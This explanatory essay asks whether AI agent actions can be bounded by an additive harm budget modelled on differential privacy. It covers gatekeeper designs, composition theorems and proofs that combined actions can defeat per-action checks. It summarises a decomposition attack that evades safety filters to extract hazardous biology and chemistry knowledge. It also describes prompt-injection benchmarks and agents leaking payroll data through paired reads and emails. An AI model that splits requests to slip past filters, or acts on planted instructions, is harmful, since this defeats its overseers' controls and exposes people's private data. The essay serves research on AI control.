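# Why harm from AI actions may not add up the way privacy loss does

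## What would a harm budget for AI actions be, and why take privacy as the model?

A harm budget is a proposed limit on what an AI system may do over a long run of actions. Before each action takes effect, a checker assigns it a number, called the charge, and adds it to a running total. If the total would exceed a fixed cap, the checker blocks the action or hands it to a person. The model for this is differential privacy, a mathematical standard for publishing statistics about a group of people while revealing little about any one of them. Organisations that hold personal data can use it to add up the privacy lost with each release and stop releasing statistics when the total reaches a limit. Whether the same method works for harm is an open question, and nobody has proved that it can't.

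AI agents, which are language models with access to tools such as email, databases and payment systems, create the need for a harm budget. Suppose an office agent can read a firm's private files, email people outside the firm, and order supplies. It might make several thousand tool calls in a month. It can reasonably read the payroll file, because the finance director asked for a forecast. It can also write to a supplier, and order £400 of paper, because the firm's limit is £500 per order. A checker that looks at one call at a time may well approve all of these, along with an email that gives the supplier a figure from the payroll file and the twelfth £400 order of the day. The firm still needs a way to measure the total risk it has taken on.

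Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *G-CARB*, measured how far a per-action figure can mislead. They replayed logged runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does ordinary tasks while some of the text it reads contains an attacker's planted instructions. One of the gates they compared aimed to keep the rate of harm per executed action below a limit, and by that measure it succeeded. Yet at three of the four settings they report, the share of whole runs in which harm occurred was the same as with no gate at all: 13.3% at two of them and 22.5% at the third. The arithmetic behind this is simple. One leak in a run of fifty actions is a harm rate of 2% per action, and the leak has still happened. (That gate also saw only the proposed action and none of the history, so the choice of unit may not explain the whole failure.)

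### The gatekeeper

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), gives the fullest account of a checker that stands between an AI and the world. The design has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then tries to prove that the AI, or a particular output of it, meets the specification according to the world model, or at least to put an upper bound on the chance that it does not. Every output needs the verifier's approval, so the AI never acts on the world directly. A checker that approves or blocks each proposed action before it takes effect is called a gatekeeper.

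ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, took up the idea in a funding programme first led by Dalrymple. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other agents within agreed limits for one application, such as balancing an electricity grid. The current director, Ammann, writes in a revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the original plan was also to build agreement that powerful AI should only operate through such gatekeepers. She now thinks timely international agreement is less likely, and the programme has turned to tools for machine-checked proof and to applications, beginning with cybersecurity. Part of the original idea survives in the kind of specification the programme wants to be able to write. One of her examples is an upper bound on the probability of a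 harmful outcome, relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing.

A harm budget is for a gatekeeper that sees actions as they come. A gatekeeper that could verify an agent's entire course of action wouldn't need one, because it could bound the total risk directly. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even this whole-plan guarantee weakens as the plan gets longer. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most 0.001 at each step. A plan proved safe over 1,000 steps is then actually safe with probability at least 0.999^1000, which is only about 37%. They suggest deploying a system for a limited period and verifying it again before each renewal. That makes each proof easier, but someone must still total the risk across the periods.

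They also acknowledge that "harm" is a vague word with disputed edge cases, and that a measurable proxy for harm may stop tracking it once a capable system optimises against the proxy. Both problems apply to a harm budget.

### Differential privacy and its budget

Steinke and Ullman (2020), in *Why Privacy Needs Composition*, give the standard example of what differential privacy guards against. A firm asks its health insurer how many employees have claimed for a sensitive condition. On Monday the answer is 416. On Tuesday a new employee joins, the firm asks again, and the answer is 417. The firm can learn little about anyone from either number alone, but by comparing them it learns that the new employee has the condition. The remedy is to add random noise to each answer, so that the insurer reports, say, 420 on Monday and 415 on Tuesday. Both figures are accurate enough for planning, and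 the noise hides the difference of one.

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, first published in 2006, turned this into a definition. A dataset is a collection of records, one per person. Two datasets are neighbouring if they differ in one person's record. A mechanism is a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and releases an output, such as a count with noise added. A mechanism M is ε-differentially private (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

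Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

If ε is 0.1, for instance, e^ε is about 1.105, so one person's record can raise the probability of any output by at most about a tenth. The condition applies to all outputs and all neighbouring pairs, regardless of what an attacker already knows.

The definition is based on the log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of how much more probable an outcome is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose that in a survey about drug use, each person gives the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer with probability 1/4. The survey then records "yes" with probability 0.75 for someone who uses drugs and 0.25 for someone who doesn't. A "yes" is three times as probable if the person uses drugs, so the log-likelihood ratio is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. A "no" gives −1.10. An employer who had put the chance of drug use at 20%,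 or odds of 1 to 4, and who then sees a "yes" should move to odds of 3 to 4, about 43%. The employer is still far from certain, and no further analysis of that one answer can reveal more.

When the two hypotheses are neighbouring datasets, the log-likelihood ratio of the released output is called the privacy loss, and ε is the largest privacy loss the mechanism allows. In the survey, ε is 1.10.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of the log-likelihood ratio, taken under the first hypothesis. For the survey that is 0.75 × 1.10 + 0.25 × (−1.10), or about 0.55. The average is lower than the maximum of 1.10 because the answer favors the wrong hypothesis a quarter of the time. It can also stay low when a few very rare outputs are highly revealing. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, does not use KL divergence as the standard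 of privacy, roughly because it responds too weakly to unlikely bad events.

A data holder making many releases sets an overall ε and divides it among them. Steinke compares this budget to money. Privacy losses provably add, so the shares only need to sum to the overall ε. A common mechanism for counts adds noise whose average size is 1/ε. With an overall ε of 1, an insurer could answer ten questions at 0.1 each, with a typical error of ten people per answer, or a hundred questions at 0.01 each, with a typical error of a hundred. For a true count of 417, an error of ten is tolerable, but an error of a hundred makes the answer hardly useful. Dwork and colleagues call the choice of the overall ε a matter of policy. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used the method, and the US standards agency NIST regards it as relatively mature, though lacking common standards.

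### Why the comparison tempts

Privacy researchers have already faced the gatekeeper's problem. Before differential privacy, data holders removed names and other identifiers and judged each dataset by itself. This failed because an unusual combination of harmless attributes can identify a person, especially when an attacker has other sources. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) argue that developers make the same mistake when they guard language models by judging each answer by itself. They had one model break a forbidden question into innocent-looking smaller ones, put these to a second model behind safety filters, and assemble the replies. On questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, this extracted more forbidden knowledge than a well-known jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into answering outright), and the difference was statistically significant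 in three of the four comparisons. It also triggered the filters less often. With one of the attacking models, the biology questions triggered 0.34 warnings per attack, compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak.

They hope for a change in AI safety like the one differential privacy brought to data protection, and they prove a bound on how much several answers leak together. Their case is strongest for harm that consists of somebody learning something, which is also what privacy loss measures. The payroll figure in the supplier's inbox is that kind of harm, but the twelve orders of paper are not.

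The privacy model has a second attraction, which may be the larger one for a gatekeeper. Steinke notes that organisations releasing differentially private statistics about the same people need not coordinate or know what the others have published or will publish, because each guarantee still holds when the releases are combined. With a comparable guarantee, a gatekeeper could approve an email today without foreseeing every later action that might turn it into a disaster. Approving actions one at a time would then be sound, which it currently is not.

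Agents make even a privacy budget harder to keep. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in language-model agents, points out that an agent sends many queries in one session, so privacy loss has to be counted across the whole session. The survey lists this as an open problem.

### Harm, influence and resources

The meaning of "budget" depends on what is being counted. Resources are the easiest to count: money, access, computing power, or the number of calls. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) presents a budget of this type. It enforces limits that the user's request implies, such as at most three emails. It also tracks total tool calls, calls that change something, and the amount of text the model processes, with thresholds at the 95th percentile of past harmless runs. The paper's motivating case is an agent that keeps restarting a service because of a planted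 log entry. Each restart is permitted, but together they keep the service down. A simple count can catch this, and on the hardest of the paper's four benchmarks the full system cut the success rate of attacks from 38.7% to 16.5%. The thresholds work more as alarms than as caps, because when an agent crosses one, the monitor prompts it to reconsider and then raises the threshold by half.

Influence is how much the AI changes what happens, and it makes sense only relative to a baseline course of events. One such baseline, used by Ammann, is what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. Large influence may be welcome. For example, an office agent that reorganises the whole firm's calendar has changed a great deal and perhaps harmed nobody.

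Harm is how bad the outcome is, and it depends on much more than the action. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a risk budget for AI systems, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period, and observes that the figure for one and the same model can change with its data, its computing resources and the conditions of its use. For the office agent the three counts come apart quickly:

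| Action | Resources | Influence | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the payroll file | One file read | Nothing outside the agent has changed | None yet |
| Emails a payroll figure to a supplier | One email | The supplier knows something new | Staff lose confidentiality |
| Moves the £400 paper order to a cheaper supplier | £400 | One supplier gains a customer, another loses one | Little or none to the firm |
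| Places the twelfth £400 order of the day | £400 | The firm holds £4,800 of paper | Waste, if nobody needs it |

### The charge and the harm

Whatever the budget counts, the gatekeeper sets the charge before the action, and harm may or may not follow. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) separates the charge from the harm, as an insurer would. Each action has a charge set in advance, relative to a fixed safe alternative (for a deletion, writing the proposal to a log instead), and the charge is deducted from a reserve. Actions that only read have a charge of zero, but they draw on a separate allowance for reads. Under these rules, the payroll read takes nothing from the reserve, and any charge for the leak has to fall on the email.

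*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a harm budget in the full sense. Its optional ledger charges each tool call the estimated probability that the call is wrong multiplied by the estimated damage if it is, and blocks direct execution when the total would exceed a cap. The paper describes this as "conditional accounting, not a reliability guarantee", because the total is meaningful only if every charge is at least as large as the true expected harm of its action.

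Yu and colleagues avoid the problem by deducting nothing from the budget in advance. Their ledger records harmful events over a whole logged run, and they use many such runs to set the threshold at which the gate will stop an agent in future. The ledger records an event when private data reaches someone outside, not when the agent reads it, and the event stays recorded even if the agent later makes amends.

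In differential privacy, a theorem ties the amount deducted from the budget to the privacy loss. If a mechanism is ε-differentially private, no output can cause any person a privacy loss greater than ε, whoever receives it and whatever they do with it. The gatekeeper has no such theorem for the payroll file, and it must decide how much to deduct for the read before anyone knows whether an email will follow.

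## Why does privacy loss add up?

Privacy losses add because probabilities multiply. Suppose the person in the drug use survey is asked the same question in a second survey, with fresh randomness, and the true answer is again recorded with probability 3/4. The chance of two "yes" records is 3/4 × 3/4, or 9/16, for a drug user and 1/16 for someone who doesn't use drugs. Two "yes" records are nine times as probable for a user, and the natural logarithm of 9 is 2.20, twice the 1.10 of a single "yes". The employer's odds go from 1 to 4 at the start to 3 to 4 after the first "yes" and 9 to 4 after the second, which is about 69%. If the second record is a "no" instead, the losses of 1.10 and −1.10 cancel and the employer is back at 20%.

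### Basic composition

The general argument works in the same way. Write y₁, …, yₖ for the outputs of k releases. Under a dataset x, the probability of the whole sequence is a product:

Pr[y₁, …, yₖ | x] = Pr[y₁ | x] × Pr[y₂ | x, y₁] × … × Pr[yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁].

The same formula holds for a neighbouring dataset x′. Dividing one by the other and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

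privacy loss of the sequence = loss from y₁ + loss from y₂ given y₁ + … + loss from yₖ given everything before it.

This identity holds for any sequence of random outputs, private or not. A budget also requires an upper bound on each term. If the i-th mechanism is εᵢ-differentially private whatever the earlier outputs were, its term is at most εᵢ, and the total is at most ε₁ + … + εₖ. This result, called basic composition, gives a bound of kε for k releases at ε each.

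Analysts often choose a question after reading the earlier answers. A firm that gets a noisy count of 420 may then ask for the count by age. The probability of the sequence now includes an extra factor, the chance that the firm asks that question. Because the firm bases its choice on the earlier answers and never sees the dataset, this factor is the same under x and x′ and cancels in the ratio of the two probabilities. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) describes a much more hostile setting, in which an attacker uses all earlier outputs to pick a new pair of databases, a query and a mechanism at every step. A fixed hidden bit determines whether the answers come from the first or the second database of each pair. The basic bound still holds if each mechanism is private and draws independent randomness.

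kε is also the smallest bound that holds for every possible output. Steinke shows this with an example in which one person's record raises each of k counts by one. If the noise added to every count is positive, each answer favours the same dataset by the full ε, and the losses total exactly kε. The probability of this is 1 in 2ᵏ.

### Advanced composition

Over a hundred releases, that worst case is so unlikely that a data holder willing to ignore such events can fit more releases into the same privacy budget. For example, a survey with ε = 0.1 records the true answer about 52.5% of the time. Each record gives a privacy loss of +0.1 or −0.1 with nearly equal chances, so the average loss (the KL divergence) is only 0.005. Over 100 such surveys, the total loss averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 1. The total reaches the basic bound of 10 only if all 100 records are true, which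 has a probability of about 1 in 10²⁸.

Privacy researchers exploit this with a second parameter, δ (delta), which they add to the right-hand side of the definition:

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

Roughly, the privacy loss stays below ε except with probability δ. Under advanced composition, as Kairouz and colleagues state it, k releases that are each ε-differentially private together meet this weaker condition with a total of

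ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

With k = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the logarithm is 13.8, so the first term is 0.1 × √2,763, or 5.26. The second is 100 × 0.1 × 0.105, or 1.05. The total is about 6.3, compared with 10 under the basic rule. Steinke's *Composition Basics* (2022) has a tighter version with kε²/2 as the second term, which lowers the total to about 5.8.

| Releases at ε = 0.1 | Basic rule | Advanced, standard form | Advanced, tighter form |
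|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27.1 | 21.6 |

For ten releases, plain addition gives the better figure. With these settings, the standard advanced formula gives a better one only from the 35th release, and the gap then widens because its first term grows with the square root of k. For the insurer with a hundred questions and an overall ε of 1, accepting a δ of 10⁻⁶ allows less noise, which cuts the typical error per answer from a hundred people to about 54.

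The drawback of δ is that it allows exceptions to the limit set by ε. Harvard University's *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2025), a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a mechanism that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's whole record. This mechanism satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, so δ has to be far smaller than one over the number of people in the data.

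### Budgets set along the way

The discussion so far has assumed that the data holder fixes the ε of every release before making the first one. A gatekeeper couldn't do that, because it doesn't know what the agent will propose next. Data analysts find it awkward too. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2023) describes an analyst who learns from earlier results that one more computation will answer the question, and who would like to use all the remaining privacy budget on it.

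The remedy is a privacy filter, a rule that stops answering requests when the next one would exceed the privacy budget. The simplest kind, shown in the Harvard slides, starts with a total budget ε. When a request arrives with its own ε₁, the filter answers if ε₁ is no more than what remains, and subtracts it. Otherwise it refuses. In every possible history, the ε values of the answered requests add up to at most ε, so by the identity above, the privacy loss of every possible sequence is also at most ε. A refusal reveals nothing more, because it depends only on requests that the analyst chose using outputs they already had.

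This is almost exactly the procedure that a harm budget would copy, with charges in place of the ε's.

Whitehouse and colleagues show that a filter can also achieve the tighter bound of advanced composition, with the same constants as when all the ε's are fixed beforehand. Their filter adds up the squares of the ε's. With an overall limit of 5.8 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the squares may sum to about 1. An analyst who has made 60 releases at 0.1 has used 0.6. If those results lead the analyst to want more accuracy, the remaining 0.4 allows ten releases at 0.2 instead of forty more at 0.1.

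This freedom has a limit, which researchers found only recently. The most accurate way to keep a privacy account is to track the whole distribution of the privacy loss instead of one number per release. Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, and Tran, Koskela and colleagues (2026), in *f-Differential Privacy Filters*, proved independently that a filter can fail if it tracks this distribution and stops when the combined distribution crosses a preset line. The failure comes from pairs of mechanisms where neither is more private against every attacker. One might give more help to an attacker who can tolerate few false alarms, the other to an attacker who can tolerate many. Either would fit the budget as a follow-up to the first release. But an analyst who reads the first output and then picks whichever follow-up is more revealing in that case can exceed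 the budget, even though both choices pass the filter's check. Tran and colleagues construct an example from mechanisms commonly used in private machine learning.

Regehr and colleagues show that exact tracking is safe for every budget only when all the possible totals across releases can be ranked in a single order from more to less private. Nearly all realistic sets of queries fail this condition. For budgets in ε and δ, both parameters can then come out worse than intended, but only by a factor that grows slowly. This problem doesn't affect the plain filter, which adds up worst-case ε's. To use this kind of filter reliably for harm, each action's harm would also have to be expressed as a worst-case number on one scale.

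### Five properties behind the sum

The derivation rests on five properties. A harm budget would need to share them or find a substitute for each.

1. Exact additivity. The privacy loss of a sequence equals the sum of the losses at each step, given the steps before. There is no further term for the way releases interact, because conditioning on the history has already taken care of it.

2. A worst-case bound at each step, given the history. Before a release, the data holder knows a number that the loss cannot exceed, whatever came earlier and whichever output comes now.

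3. One fixed pair of datasets throughout. Every term in the sum compares the same two possibilities, such as Alice's record being in the data or not. Regehr and colleagues fix a single pair at the start and never change it. When releases differ on what counts as neighbouring, the sum loses its meaning. Küchler, Viand and colleagues (2025), in *DPolicy*, point to Wikimedia, whose statistics on viewing and on editing pages came with different definitions of a user and different time scales. Each guarantee makes sense by itself, but working out the combined risk is hard and may be impossible.

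4. Randomness the designer controls. The probabilities in the definition come only from noise that the data holder adds, fresh for each release. The bound therefore needs no assumption about how people behave, what the data look like or what an attacker knows.

5. Immunity to post-processing. Nothing that anyone does with an output afterwards, without going back to the data, can raise the privacy loss. To see why, suppose a firm feeds the output y into some calculation f. The event that f(y) lands in a set T is the same as the event that y lands in the set of outputs that f sends to T, and the definition already covers every set of outputs.

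### What happens without them

Two releases can each reveal nothing about a secret when seen alone, yet reveal it completely when combined. Let s be a secret bit, say 1 if Alice has a certain illness and 0 if she doesn't, and let r be the result of a fair coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1. One release is r, and the other is s XOR r, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The first has nothing to do with Alice. The second, seen alone, is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever s is. Each release alone therefore has a privacy loss of zero. But anyone who has both can XOR them to recover s with certainty, so the privacy loss of the pair is infinite.

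The identity still holds here. The loss from the first release is 0, and the loss from the second, given the first, is infinite. The ceiling fails because it was calculated for the second release alone, although the first had already used the same coin. With a fresh coin for each release, the ceiling for a release alone is also the ceiling given the history. Property 4 supports property 2 in this way, which is why the theorem requires independent randomness.

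Statistical agencies face a version of this problem because many of their figures come from random samples. Sampling gives some privacy, since an attacker can't be sure that a given person was in the sample. But Bailie (2025), in *Differential Privacy in Statistical Agencies*, warns that privacy losses no longer sum when the samples behind two statistics depend on each other. Suppose an agency samples 1% of the population and publishes a statistic with ε = 3. If Alice is in the sample, her record can make an output up to e³, or about 20, times as probable. Since she has only a 1% chance of being sampled, her presence in the population raises the probability by a factor of at most 0.99 + 0.01 × 20, or 1.19. For two such statistics from independent samples, the factor is at most 1.19², or about 1.4. If both come from the same sample, the factor for someone in that sample can be as high as e⁶,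 or about 403, and the overall factor can reach 0.99 + 0.01 × 403, or about 5.

Older privacy methods had no protection against combination at all. A table is k-anonymous if every person in it shares their listed attributes, such as postcode area and age band, with at least k − 1 others. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, imagine two hospitals in one city that each publish such a table. Alice's employer knows that she is 28, knows her postcode, and knows that she visited both. In one table she could be any of four patients, whose conditions are AIDS, heart disease and, twice, a viral infection. In the other she could be any of six, with AIDS, tuberculosis, flu or cancer. Only AIDS is on both lists. When Ganta and colleagues ran the same attack on two census databases, it worked against k-anonymity and two of its refinements.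 (They add, fairly, that nobody had designed these methods for a world with several independent releases.)

The mathematics of differential privacy can fail if we replace its worst-case requirement with a requirement that little leaks when the data are typical. *Why Privacy Needs Composition* gives an example. Take 10,000 people with one random bit each. Mechanism A publishes a noisy copy of the data in which each bit is right 55% of the time. Mechanism B takes a user's guess at the whole dataset and publishes everything if the guess matches more than 52.5% of the bits. Otherwise it returns nothing. Against random data, a blind guess succeeds less than once in a million tries, so B looks very safe on average. But A's output matches about 55% of the bits, so a user who submits it to B gets the full dataset almost every time. B's average was correct for random data, but after A's release the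 data are no longer random from the user's point of view. *Why Privacy Needs Composition* presents B as a stand-in for any algorithm that behaves well nearly always and fails completely on a few rare inputs.

Pufferfish is a more ambitious alternative to differential privacy, which considers what happens when one person's record changes and the others stay the same. That makes little sense for an infectious disease, for example, where one person's illness affects the records of the whole family. Under Pufferfish, the data holder lists the secrets to protect and some plausible distributions for the data, including correlations. Each output must then be about equally probable whichever value a secret takes, averaged over those distributions. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that a mechanism can leak nothing by this standard when it runs once, yet reveal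 the entire dataset in as few as two runs.

Their construction extends the two-bit trick to more bits. The smallest version uses three bits, a, b and c, each set by a fair coin toss. On each run, the mechanism randomly outputs either the pair (a XOR b, a XOR c) or the single bit a XOR b XOR c. After one run, each bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Someone who has seen both kinds of output, which takes three runs on average, can XOR the pair together to get b XOR c, XOR that with the single bit to get a, and then work out b and c. Bai and colleagues call their examples pathological and test two repairs, protecting every bit as a secret and adding more distributions. Neither prevents the collapse in general, unless the data holder adds so many distributions, including unrealistic ones, that the outputs become useless.

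They then prove that, with finitely many possible datasets and outputs, Pufferfish losses add only if the mechanisms satisfy some extra inequalities. For these inequalities to survive post-processing, each must take the same form as in differential privacy, where the probability of an output under one particular dataset is at most e^ε times its probability under another. So Pufferfish, which starts from quite different ideas, needs differential privacy's comparison of two fixed datasets in order to have a budget.

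*Differential privacy from axioms* (Blanc, Pires and Pitassi, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion less directly. It considers any numerical measure of privacy that meets four conditions. Reordering the data or relabelling its values must not make privacy worse, and a private algorithm must not reveal nearly the whole dataset. The measure must grow more slowly than the number of releases, and it must improve in proportion to the size of the sample. If an algorithm is private by such a measure, a differentially private algorithm can do the same task with a sample that is larger by a polynomial factor. The theorem is about learning from independent samples, so it doesn't apply to Pufferfish's correlated data, let alone to the actions of an AI. Still, composition is evidently rare even among measures that researchers designed for privacy, so we shouldn't expect a measure of harm to have it by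 default.

### How privacy loss bounds harm

Differential privacy does have something to say about harm, and it is surprisingly general. Let h(y) be the harm that follows when a mechanism releases the output y. It can be any function that is never negative. It may be zero for most outputs and enormous for a few, and because of property 5 it may include whatever an insurer, an employer or a thief later does with the output. Multiplying each line of the definition by h(y) and adding up gives

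expected harm under x = Σ Pr[M(x) = y] × h(y) ≤ Σ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) = y] × h(y) = e^ε × expected harm under x′.

If Alice's expected harm is £200 when her record is left out, then with ε = 0.1 it is at most about £221 when her record is included. *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, by McSherry and Talwar, was an early paper to use the guarantee this way, to limit how much one participant can affect an outcome under arbitrary utility functions.

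Privacy harms don't have to add, even though privacy losses do. If the employer in the example of the two drug surveys dismisses anyone with two "yes" records but ignores a single one, neither survey does any harm alone. With both, a drug user loses the job with probability 9/16 and a non-user with probability 1/16. The inequality still holds, and it is exact, because the first probability is 9 times the second and 9 is e^2.20.

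The log-likelihood ratio, then, is what adds up. Harm enters the analysis only once, at the end, when someone applies h to the complete sequence of outputs. Nobody has shown that privacy harm itself adds up, and differential privacy doesn't depend on it doing so.

The bound lets harm rise by a factor of up to e^ε, so it weakens quickly as the privacy budget ε grows. A total ε of 1 allows a factor of 2.7, but a total of 10, which basic composition gives for a hundred releases at 0.1 each, allows a factor of 22,000. Küchler and colleagues note that from about ε = 7 the worst-case guarantee is effectively meaningless.

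Harm must also never be negative, so benefits cannot be subtracted from it. *Differential Privacy in Game Theory and Mechanism Design* (2014), a set of lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania, includes this caution. Suppose one output costs Alice £100 and the other gains her £100. If both are equally likely, her expected loss is zero. If her record shifts the chances to 52.5% for the loss and 47.5% for the gain, her expected loss becomes £5, which is more than any multiple of zero.

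If the budget uses δ, as advanced composition does, the bound gains another term, equal to δ times the worst possible harm. With a δ of 10⁻⁶ and a worst case of £50,000, this term is five pence. If the worst possible harm is unlimited, the bound becomes infinite. An organisation that worries mainly about rare disasters should therefore think carefully before accepting the smaller total of 6.3 in place of 10.

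The largest gap is that the inequality limits how much worse things get because Alice's record is in the data, but not how bad they would have been anyway. Dwork (2011) explains this with a parable about a smoker called Mary. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums go up. They would have gone up whether or not her record was in the study, so the finding harmed her, not her participation. The finding also helped her, since she then joined a programme to quit smoking. The Harvard slides give a less comfortable case, in which a survey finds that the Asian residents of a town nearly always register as Democrats, and a Republican boss infers that an Asian employee is a Democrat. The employee feels that the survey has violated his privacy. By the standard of differential privacy it may well not have, because the finding would have been much the same without his data.

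This is a sensible place for a data holder to draw the line, since any useful study teaches people things. The same inequality holds if a trusted policy replaces the neighbouring dataset, but a gatekeeper has to care about the harm an action does. In Dwork's parable, the action is publishing the study. An AI that published it could raise the premiums of every smoker in the country, even though publication might use an ε of only 0.01 from the privacy budget.

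## When is the harm of a sequence greater than the sum of its parts?

Adding up charges only makes sense if harms combine in certain ways. Let H(S) be the harm, in pounds, caused by an agent carrying out a set S of actions, where doing nothing causes no harm. Suppose also that the gatekeeper knows H exactly. No real gatekeeper does, but this assumption separates the problem of combining harms from the problem of estimating them, and some harm budgets fail even with perfect estimates.

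The obvious charge for an action is its stand-alone harm, meaning the harm it would do if the agent did nothing else.

### Harm that overlaps and harm that combines

Suppose the office agent emails the same payroll figure to the same supplier five times. Any one of these emails would do £1,000 of harm by itself. All five together also do £1,000, because after the first one the supplier already knows the figure. Harm of this kind is subadditive: the whole is at most the sum of the parts taken alone. For any two sets of actions S and T,

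H(S and T together) ≤ H(S) + H(T).

Taking a set apart one action at a time gives

H(a₁, …, aₖ) ≤ H(a₁) + H(a₂, …, aₖ) ≤ … ≤ H(a₁) + H(a₂) + … + H(aₖ).

The last sum is the running total of the charges, so if the total stays within the cap, the harm does too. With a cap of £3,000, the gatekeeper would stop the agent after three emails, having charged £3,000 for £1,000 of actual harm, which wastes £2,000 of the allowance.

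Harm is superadditive when the harm of a sequence is at least the sum of the stand-alone harms of its actions. When it is strictly greater, adding up the stand-alone harms understates the total. Suppose one email gives the supplier a list of staff names with their payroll numbers, and another gives a table of payroll numbers and salaries. Neither email alone reveals what anybody earns, but with both, the supplier can look up everyone's salary. Each email has a stand-alone harm of zero, so the gatekeeper's running total is still zero after the leak.

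The running total of stand-alone charges can be less than the actual harm only if some set of actions does more harm together than its members would do separately. Many harms are a mixture. For example, the two payroll emails do more harm together than they would separately, but a second copy of either one adds no harm.

### Thresholds

The gatekeeper can sometimes solve this problem by charging something other than stand-alone harm. Suppose the firm's stockroom has space for nine orders of paper, and a tenth would block the fire exit. Each order is harmless by itself, so the stand-alone charges add up to zero however many orders the agent places. If the gatekeeper instead charges one unit per order and caps the total at nine, it blocks the tenth order without blocking any that are safe.

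The harm here goes from zero to its full amount in one step, which is about as superadditive as harm can be. Charging each order the same amount still works because the orders are interchangeable and only their number matters. If the orders differed in size, the gatekeeper could just as easily charge by volume. If the firm isn't sure whether the stockroom holds nine orders or fifteen, it can set the cap at nine, though it might then run short of paper.

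### A hundred reads or a hundred emails

Counting actions doesn't work when the harm requires two different kinds of action. For example, an agent might read private files 100 times and send 100 emails to outsiders. The reads alone are harmless because nothing leaves the firm, and so are the emails alone, because the agent has nothing private to put in them. But one read plus one email can leak a file. This example assumes that the gatekeeper can't tell which of these pairs are innocent, so its goal is to block them all.

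Suppose every action has a fixed charge, which may differ between reads and between emails, and the total charge is capped at B. The gatekeeper can block every pair of a read and an email only if the charge for any read plus the charge for any email exceeds B. If r is the lowest charge for a read and e is the lowest charge for an email, then r + e > B, so at least one of them is greater than B/2. If r is greater than B/2, any two reads together exceed the cap, so the gatekeeper can approve at most one read. If e is greater than B/2, the gatekeeper can approve at most one email.

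Any additive budget that blocks every pairing of a read with an email therefore allows at most one read or at most one email, even though 100 of either alone would be safe. With a cap of 100, the firm could count each read as 1 and each email as 99.5. The agent could then make 100 reads or send one email. If the firm counts every action as 51, the agent can take only one action in total.

Conversely, suppose the firm requires the cap to allow either 100 reads or 100 emails, where every read uses the same amount of the cap and so does every email. Each action can then use at most a hundredth of the cap, and a read plus an email at most a fiftieth, so the gatekeeper will allow the leak. Using several budgets doesn't help, because the pair uses at most a fiftieth of each.

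Harm also depends on the order of actions. An email can't contain a file that the agent hasn't read yet, so sending the email before reading the file is safe. A running total is the same in either order, so a budget that blocks reading the file and then sending the email must also block the safe order.

Holding an agent's external emails for approval once it has read a private file works much better than any of these budgets. Accountants similarly forbid the person who sets up a supplier's account from also approving its invoices. The rule works because it depends on what has already happened. The gatekeeper could imitate it by charging nothing for an email sent before any read and the whole cap for one sent afterwards, but it would then need a reason to assign the whole charge to the email when the leak also required the read.

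The proof applies when harm needs ingredients of different kinds and the gatekeeper can't recognise the dangerous combinations more precisely. It doesn't apply to the stockroom or to an agent that simply spends too much.

### Safe capabilities that are unsafe together

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a related result about capabilities, the things a system can do. In this model, rules specify which capabilities together produce others. In a trip-booking example, a price and a visa clearance together make it possible to book a flight. A set of capabilities is safe if repeatedly applying the rules never produces a forbidden one.

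The main theorem is that safe sets are not closed under union, meaning that two safe sets can combine into an unsafe one. The proof needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden and the single rule is that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. The sets {u₁} and {u₂} are each safe because the rule doesn't apply to either, but their union produces f. For the office agent, u₁ could be reading private files, u₂ emailing outsiders, and f disclosing private data. This can happen only if at least one rule has two or more conditions. If every rule has only one, the combined set can't reach anything that one of the two sets couldn't already reach by itself.

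Spera's contribution is to apply this idea to AI agents. Spera concedes that the mathematics is not new. The same thing happens in Horn clauses, a standard system of logical rules, and in Petri nets, a common model of processes that run at the same time. Security researchers have also spent decades studying attackers who combine privileges that are harmless separately.

The three-capability example refutes another theorem in the paper, which states that the number of capabilities gained is submodular, meaning that each addition brings less the more capabilities there already are. If the theorem were true, the gains would be subadditive, and a budget that counted each gain separately would cover the combined gain. In the example, starting from nothing, u₁ alone gives one capability and u₂ alone gives one, but both together give three.

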